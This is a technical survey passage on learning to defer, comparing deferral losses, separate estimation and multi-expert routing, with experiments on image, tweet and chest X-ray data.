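Separate training can make better use of incomplete data. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 labelled X-rays but a radiologist's answers on only 1,000 of them. The classifier can learn from all the images, and only the model that estimates the radiologist's accuracy needs the radiologist's answers. Joint training in its basic form can use only the 1,000 X-rays that have both a label and an answer.

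Charusaie and colleagues' error bounds include the classifier's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model class can fit random labels on a sample of a given size. This term typically falls with the square root of the sample size, so 100 times as many images would cut it to about a tenth. The terms for the deferral rule still depend on the 1,000 expert answers. The comparison assumes that the model class contains the best possible classifier, in which case joint training is no more accurate. A small model class may not contain it, so joint training could be more accurate but still need more data with expert answers, and the bounds do not show which matters more. Mozannar and Sontag argue that when every example has an expert answer, joint training needs less data because it fits one model instead of two.

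A third option is to use a separate model of the expert to complete the data for joint training. Charusaie and colleagues' algorithm, Disagreement on Disagreements, keeps every candidate model of the expert's errors that fits the answers so far, and queries the expert only on inputs where those candidates differ. It then uses one of the remaining candidates to fill in the missing expert data and trains the classifier and deferral rule together. The number of expert answers needed to reach a system loss of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ in their bounds for randomly chosen examples. This result assumes that the class contains an error-free system and that some candidate predicts the expert's errors exactly from $x$. An expert with side information would usually violate the second assumption.

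Mozannar and colleagues recommend separate estimation as the first method to try, and joint training when the classifier needs to adapt to the expert.

### An error-free system that the deferral loss misses

Joint training helps a small model only if minimising the loss leads to a good pair of classifier and deferral rule. Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that minimising the deferral loss can fail to find a good pair even when the model class contains one that makes no errors. They attribute this to the loss penalising a system for not fitting the label even on cases it defers. The failure can occur with only three points on a line.

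| $x$ | Share of cases | Label | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | class 1 | wrong |
| 2 | 10% | class 2 | wrong |
| 3 | 80% | class 1 | right |

Let all scores be linear in $x$. With $g_1=0$, $g_2=x-1.5$ and $g_\bot=4(x-2.5)$, the system makes no errors. It predicts class 1 at the first point and class 2 at the second, and defers the third.

In any error-free system, $g_2-g_1$ is at most zero at $x=1$ and at least zero at $x=2$. Since this difference is linear, it is also at least zero at $x=3$, so $p_2\ge p_1$ there. Given this constraint, the loss $-\log p_1-\log p_\bot$ at $x=3$ is lowest when $p_1=p_2=\tfrac14$ and $p_\bot=\tfrac12$, where it equals 2.08. The average loss of an error-free system is therefore at least $0.8\times2.08=1.66$.

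Now let class 2 trail class 1 by the same margin everywhere. The softmax for class 1, class 2 and $\bot$ can then come as close as one likes to $(0.9,0.1,0)$ at the first two points and $(0.45,0.05,0.5)$ at the third. The average loss is

$$0.1\times0.105+0.1\times2.303+0.8\times1.492=1.43$$

This system predicts class 1 at $x=2$ and errs on 10% of cases, but its loss is well below that of every system that makes no errors. More data would not change the outcome. A linear classifier trained separately with cross-entropy also errs at $x=2$, so joint training with the deferral loss has no advantage on this problem.

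### Losses with both kinds of consistency

The blended loss, which has no penalty for ignoring the label when the system rightly defers, avoids this failure. Mozannar and colleagues left open whether it was also Bayes-consistent, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong took up the question in 2024 with a wider family of losses. They started from a way of rewriting the system loss. Let $a$ be the system's action and $c=\mathbf 1[m\ne y]$ the expert's error. Deferring is never the same action as predicting the true label, so the system loss on one example equals

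$$c\,\mathbf 1[a\neq y]+(1-c)\,\mathbf 1[a\neq y\text{ and }a\neq\bot]$$

Replacing the two error counts with a decreasing function $\Psi$ of the probability on acceptable actions gives

$$c\,\Psi(p_y)+(1-c)\,\Psi(p_y+p_\bot)$$

With $\Psi(t)=-\log t$ this is the blended loss, which can miss the Bayes rule when the expert has side information. The choice $\Psi(t)=1-t$ does not have that problem. It gives the loss $1-p_y-\mathbf 1[m=y]\,p_\bot$, whose expected value at an input is

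$$1-\sum_k\eta_kp_k-q\,p_\bot$$

This is lowest when the action most likely to be right gets all the probability. On input A, the lowest value is 0.4, at $p_\bot=1$, which equals the Bayes rule's error. The loss is at least one third on every example where the system errs, so it is also realizable-consistent for classes closed under scaling, by the same argument as for the mixture loss.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* extended this approach to several experts in 2025. Montreuil and colleagues analyse a form in which the loss is $1-S$, where $S$ is the total probability of the true class and all the correct experts. They point out that its gradient can be very weak. The derivatives that raise the scores of acceptable actions add up to $S(1-S)$, which is 0.0099 when $S=0.01$, compared with 1.98 under the deferral loss when a single expert is right. So a loss can have both kinds of consistency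 and still be hard to train from a poor starting point.

### Separate outputs for classes and experts

Montreuil and colleagues object to using a single softmax over classes and experts. Each input has exactly one true class, but any number of experts may be right about it. Because softmax outputs sum to one, raising one expert's share must lower others, including those of equally reliable experts.

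Another objection is that the gradient is multiplied by 1 plus the number of correct experts, which is 7 when six of eight experts are right. Examples that most experts get right are often easy, so training concentrates on them instead of on cases where the choice between predicting and deferring is close. Duplicate experts make this worse without adding information. On input B, the optimal shares of class 1 and the expert are 0.5 and 0.444. With eight identical copies of the expert, the shares fall to 0.122 for class 1 and 0.108 for each copy, although the best decision is the same.

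Their alternative has a softmax $p$ over the $K$ classes and a separate sigmoid output $u_j$ for each of the $J$ experts. With $m_j$ for the answer of expert $j$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbf 1[m_j=y]\log u_j+\mathbf 1[m_j\neq y]\log(1-u_j)\Big)$$

The constant $\lambda>0$ sets the weight of the experts' part of the loss. The derivative with respect to a class score is the usual $p_k-\mathbf 1[k=y]$, and with respect to expert $j$'s score it is $(\lambda/J)(u_j-\mathbf 1[m_j=y])$. Neither depends on how many other experts are right. At the minimum, the outputs equal the class probabilities and the experts' accuracies. The system takes the action with the highest estimate.

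Montreuil and colleagues prove that

$$\text{excess system loss}\ \le\ \max\Big\{2\sqrt2,\ \sqrt{2J/\lambda}\Big\}\sqrt{\text{excess surrogate loss}}$$

If the weight per expert, $\lambda/J$, is at least $1/4$, the new loss's constant is 2.83 for any number of experts. The deferral loss's constant, $\sqrt{2(J+1)}$, rises from 2 for one expert to 8.12 for 32. Comparing the constants overstates the new loss's advantage, because with a fixed weight per expert, its excess surrogate loss is a sum over experts. If the estimates for all the experts are equally inaccurate, that sum grows in proportion to $J$, and the bound still grows roughly with $\sqrt J$.

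The experiments are stronger evidence. Montreuil and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated one another. The table gives the average accuracy over four runs, in per cent. PiCCE is a variant of the deferral loss that rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert.

| Method | System: 8 | 16 | 32 | Classifier alone: 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
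| Separate outputs | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary classifier, no deferral | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| Softmax of Cao and colleagues | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 68.0 |
| Loss of 2025 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 10.5 |

Only separate outputs beat the ordinary classifier for every number of experts, by about one point. The deferral loss got worse as the number of experts grew. PiCCE lowers the scores of correct experts who are not ranked first. In Cao and colleagues' softmax, the expert estimates depend on the class scores, so errors in all the estimates affect the classifier. The 2025 loss left the classifier at chance level, and its constant system accuracy suggests that it deferred every image.

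On Covertype, a data set for predicting forest types, the experts were five trained models. The system with separate outputs reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary classifier. But the system's own classifier was 94.1% accurate, so the system would have been more accurate if it had never deferred.

Much of the objection does not apply when there is only one expert. The gradient factor is then at most 2, and there are no duplicate or competing experts to suppress. The expert's answer still affects the gradient of the class scores, and the estimate $\hat q$ can still exceed 1.

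With one expert and $\lambda=1$, the new loss equals the sum of the classifier's and the second model's losses in separate estimation. The two outputs may share the earlier layers of a network, through which the expert's record can influence the classifier. A linear model has no such layers, so its classifier learns nothing about where the expert errs. It would still fit one line to both of Mozannar and Sontag's groups and err at the second of the three points above. The coupling that the new loss removes also lets a small classifier adapt to the expert, although Montreuil and colleagues say that they see no limitations specific to their loss.

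## Experiments on images, text and chest X-rays

The deferral loss and separate estimation of the two accuracies are both Bayes-consistent, so experiments are needed to find out which does better in practice. Mozannar and Sontag compared them on five data sets. A computer program served as the expert on four of these, and people supplied the answers only on the fifth.

### Experts who know some of the classes

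The CIFAR-10 experiment used the same expert as the mixture-loss test, who knew the first $k$ of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. The classifier was a 28-layer network that reached 90.47% accuracy by itself. Networks of this type can reach 96.2%, but Mozannar and Sontag deliberately weakened theirs by using a smaller network and no data augmentation. The table gives the system accuracy of the deferral loss minus that of separate estimation, in percentage points.

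| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 1.61 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| $\alpha=1$ | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.35 |

The paper's headline figure is an average lead of 1.01 points. This corresponds to the reweighted loss with $\alpha=0.5$, whose average lead is 0.99 points if we include $k=10$, where every method scores 100%. The unweighted loss, which is the one proved consistent, leads by only 0.45 points on average.

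Another baseline was trained to recognise the first $k$ classes and deferred every image it assigned to them. Its accuracy was on average 1.94 points below that of the proposed method, and for $k$ up to 3 it was less accurate than the classifier alone. When it wrongly assigned an image to the first $k$ classes, it deferred to an expert who could only guess, even if the classifier was confident. Mozannar and Sontag conclude that deferral has to depend on both the classifier's confidence and the expert's. This explains why their method beat that baseline, but not why it beat separate estimation, which also compares the two.

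They attribute separate estimation's weaker results to its having to train two networks, which requires more data. With $k=5$ and 2,000 training images, the deferral loss reached 70.12% and separate estimation reached 62.33%. With all 50,000 images, the lead shrank to 0.88 points. The next table shows what each system did with the images.

| Training images | Coverage: deferral loss | Coverage: separate | Accuracy on kept images: deferral loss | Accuracy on kept images: separate |
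|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.7% | 69.3% | 62.8% | 50.3% |
| 2,000 | 35.9% | 72.9% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| 10,000 | 46.5% | 65.9% | 82.1% | 78.7% |
| 50,000 | 71.4% | 72.1% | 95.4% | 92.5% |

With little data, separate estimation deferred far too few images to the expert. At 2,000 training images, its classifier decided 73% of the cases and was right on 59% of them, while the expert was right on about 71% of the deferred cases. The likely cause is overconfidence, since a network that has memorised a small training set tends to assign very high probabilities to its predictions on new images. Temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data, often corrects this. Mozannar and Sontag applied it to the baselines in their chest X-ray experiments but do not mention it for CIFAR-10, so this simple correction might have removed part of the 7.8-point gap.

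Another reason to doubt the number of networks as an explanation is that the deferral loss produced identical results when the deferral score had its own network. The paper does not report this check for small training sets, but the result suggests that the loss matters more than the shared network.

The CIFAR-100 expert was right 94% of the time on the first $k$ of 100 classes and guessed on the rest. The unweighted loss was more accurate than separate estimation by an average of 1.60 points for $k$ from 30 to 90, and the two were about level for other values. Its coverage was again lower. At $k=50$ the system trained with it classified 74.5% of the images itself, compared with 86.7% for separate estimation, and both its classifier and the expert were more accurate on the images they received. It gained 1.9 points by asking the expert 12 more times per 100 images, or about six extra questions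 for each error avoided, which is worthwhile only if the expert's time is inexpensive.

### Answers from human annotators

CIFAR-10H adds about fifty crowdworkers' answers to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, Mozannar and Sontag drew one of these answers at random. The resulting annotator, a composite of many people, was right 95.22% of the time, and its accuracy on individual classes ranged from 90.5% to 97.9%.

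The 50,000 ordinary training images have labels but no annotators' answers. Mozannar and Sontag used half of the 10,000 annotated images for training and half for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits. They trained a network on the 5,000 annotated training images to predict whether the annotator errs, and used its predictions for the other 50,000. They then trained a model with the deferral loss on all 55,000. The loss depends only on whether the expert was right, so the first network did not have to predict which wrong answer an annotator would give. But it had few mistakes to learn from, since an annotator with this accuracy errs on only about 240 of 5,000 images.

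| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier on kept images | Annotator on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral loss, imputed answers | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% | 93.18% |
| Deferral loss, two steps | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% | 92.77% |
| Separate estimation | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% | 90.94% |

The two-step version trained on the 50,000 images first and then learned to defer from the 5,000. It scored within 0.26 points of the imputed version, about one standard deviation, so imputation itself contributed little.

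Separate estimation did slightly worse than the annotator alone. Its classifier was right on 96.1% of the images it kept, while the annotator would have been right on about 96.3% of them, given the annotator's overall accuracy, so the system saved work without improving accuracy. Under the deferral loss with imputed answers, the classifier was right on 99.2% of the images it kept, where the annotator would have been right on about 97.1%. That system made fewer errors than the annotator alone and asked the annotator about only half of the images. Compared with separate estimation, it needed about 23 extra questions for each error it avoided.

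### Offensive tweets and false positives

The text experiment used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. A language model estimated whether each tweet was in African-American English, and the simulated expert was right with a probability of 0.75 or 0.9, depending on that estimate.

The deferral loss and separate estimation performed almost equally well. With an expert who was worse on African-American English, the deferral loss scored 92.91% and separate estimation 92.42%. A system that knew the expert's error rates and each tweet's dialect group reached only 93.22%, so there was little room for improvement. With an expert who was equally good on both groups, the deferral loss scored 93.36% and separate estimation 93.22%. With an expert who was worse on the other tweets, separate estimation scored higher, at 90.60% to 90.42%.

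Mozannar and Sontag also compared false positive rates, the share of harmless tweets that a system flags as hateful or offensive. The classifier alone had a rate 0.226 higher for African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was only 0.03 for the equally good expert. Combining them through separate estimation raised the gap to 0.45, about twice the classifier's, while the deferral loss gave a gap of 0.29.

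A classifier combined with an expert can be less fair than either alone, because the gap in false-flag rates between groups depends on which mistakes the expert gets to correct. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 30 of 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 10 of 100 other harmless tweets, a gap of 0.20. If it is confident about the 30 but unsure about the 10, the system defers only the 10. If the expert clears nine of them, one false flag remains and the gap grows to 0.29, even if the expert treats both groups alike.

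The deferral loss did not reliably reduce the gap. With the expert who was worse on other tweets, the gap was 0.23 under the deferral loss and 0.15 under separate estimation. Mozannar and Sontag claim no significant improvement, but they note that joint training makes it easier to add a fairness constraint on the whole system, since the classifier can adapt.

### Chest X-rays and a fixed workload

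A radiology department may have time to read only 300 of 1,000 X-rays. To meet such a limit, Mozannar and Sontag sorted the images by the deferral score minus the top class score, $g_\bot-\max_kg_k$, and deferred those at or above a cut-off $\tau$. In this example, $\tau$ would separate the top 300 images from the other 700, giving a coverage of exactly 70% unless there are ties. Changing $\tau$ requires no retraining, so one trained model can be used for any workload. Mozannar and Sontag chose $\tau$ using the test images, but a department that decides as each patient arrives would have to set it from earlier patients, so its coverage would vary somewhat.

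The data came from CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. Each of five conditions was a separate yes-or-no task. The simulated expert was right with a fixed probability if the image showed support devices, such as tubes or a pacemaker, and with the same or a lower one if it did not. The devices stood for a medical history that a radiologist might know.

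The table shows how much the method's area under the ROC curve exceeds that of separate estimation. The expert was right 70% of the time on X-rays without devices, and either 70% or 100% of the time on X-rays with them. "Best" compares each method at its best coverage, and "average" compares their means over all coverages.

| Condition | Best: 70% expert | Best: 100% expert | Average: 70% expert | Average: 100% expert |
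|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| Oedema | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Consolidation | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.014 |

The paper's running text gives slightly different values for the uneven expert's best column, from 0.016 to 0.043. Mozannar and Sontag conclude that their method gains more as the expert becomes more uneven. The results support this clearly for the best coverage but less so for the average, which rose for four conditions and fell slightly for consolidation. They tuned $\alpha$ for each condition but describe no similar tuning for separate estimation, so part of their method's lead may come from the extra setting.

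As the training set grew, both baselines levelled off while performance with the deferral loss kept improving. This is the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10, so a need for less data cannot explain these results. The improvement came from the cases that the classifier kept.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the metric. A baseline that deferred according to the classifier's uncertainty alone had the highest accuracy on the images it kept, but a low area under the ROC curve. Most patients do not have a given condition, so its classifier was very confident in negative predictions and never deferred them. The false negatives among these predictions lowered the area under the curve.

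Since the labels describe what radiologists saw in the image, a good enough classifier would never need the expert. Mozannar and Sontag therefore repeated the comparison with the left part of every X-ray hidden. All methods got worse, but the deferral loss still performed best. When they trained on whole images and erased a random rectangle only at test time, its advantage in area under the ROC curve shrank as the rectangle grew.

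### Later tests with a single expert

Verma and Nalisnick retested the unweighted loss in 2022 against their one-vs-all loss, which had a modest but consistent advantage on CIFAR-10. The one-vs-all loss also did better on hate speech and galaxy images, and about as well on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions. The expert for HAM10000 was another network that also received details such as the patient's age and was right 74% of the time. None of their baselines estimated the expert's accuracy separately for each input, so these tests do not show whether joint training beats that approach.

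They treated the permitted workload as an upper limit and deferred only cases where $\bot$ had the highest score. They ranked these cases by $p_\bot-\max_kp_k$, which at the optimum equals $(q-\max_k\eta_k)/(1+q)$. Dividing by $1+q$ can still distort the order. For the two X-rays in the earlier example (0.68 against 0.50, and 1.00 against 0.79), the difference is 0.107 and 0.105, so the wrong one still comes first.

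Mozannar and colleagues ran the broadest retest in 2023, which included nine tasks with human answers. The table gives system accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a system that defers whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a single cut-off, regardless of the expert's strengths.

| Task | Deferral loss | Separate estimation | Confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 66.8 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
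| CIFAR-10H | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Hate speech | 91.3 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 70.7 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Chest X-ray, pneumothorax | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Chest X-ray, airspace opacity | 90.8 | 90.5 | 89.9 |

Separate estimation beat the deferral loss on six tasks, tied on one and lost on two. The plain cut-off beat the deferral loss on eight. Many of the differences are small in absolute terms. ImageNet-16H has only 1,200 images, so a lead of 3.6 points is about nine images in each test split. The hate speech result is more reliable, because 0.8 points there is about 40 tweets per split.

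These results considerably weaken the 2020 case for the deferral loss. On CIFAR-10H the ranking of the two methods reversed, though the set-ups differ. The 2023 test started from a pretrained network and had annotators' answers for all its training images, so it needed no imputation. The cut-off probably did well partly because real annotators' mistakes are harder to predict from the input than those of a simulated expert who fails on whole classes. Tuning may also have helped, since Mozannar and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise system accuracy on validation data but describe tuning only $\alpha$ for the deferral loss.

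In the hate speech and chest X-ray experiments, the true label was a consensus of several annotators, and the expert's answer was one of theirs, picked at random. If that answer also counted towards the consensus, the expert looks more accurate than an independent person would. On two further X-ray conditions, no method improved on the human alone.

On CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert ($k=5$) and a small three-layer network, the deferral loss reached 78.5% accuracy and separate estimation 62.1%. This fits the argument that joint training helps small models most. But the confidence cut-off reached 74.7% without any model of the expert, so much of the 16-point gap came from the poor performance of separate estimation.

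In another test, Mozannar and colleagues trained linear models on 1,000 artificial examples where some errors were unavoidable. The deferral loss had the lowest error of the earlier methods, at 21.4%. Their blended loss reduced this to 17.8% and their exact integer program to 11.2%, compared with 7.5% for the best possible system. The integer program used the same amount of data, so a lack of examples doesn't fully explain the deferral loss's larger error.

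None of these comparisons penalized the system for consulting the expert. When Liu and colleagues added such a penalty in their tests, the deferral loss underfitted. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) notes that the penalty also causes underfitting with the one-vs-all loss.

Recent experiments have mostly used several experts, as in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*. In 2026, Montreuil and colleagues returned to CIFAR-10H, replacing a composite annotator with real individuals who had each labelled at least 200 images. With 20 of these annotators, separate outputs reached 96.1% and the one-vs-all loss reached 95.6%.
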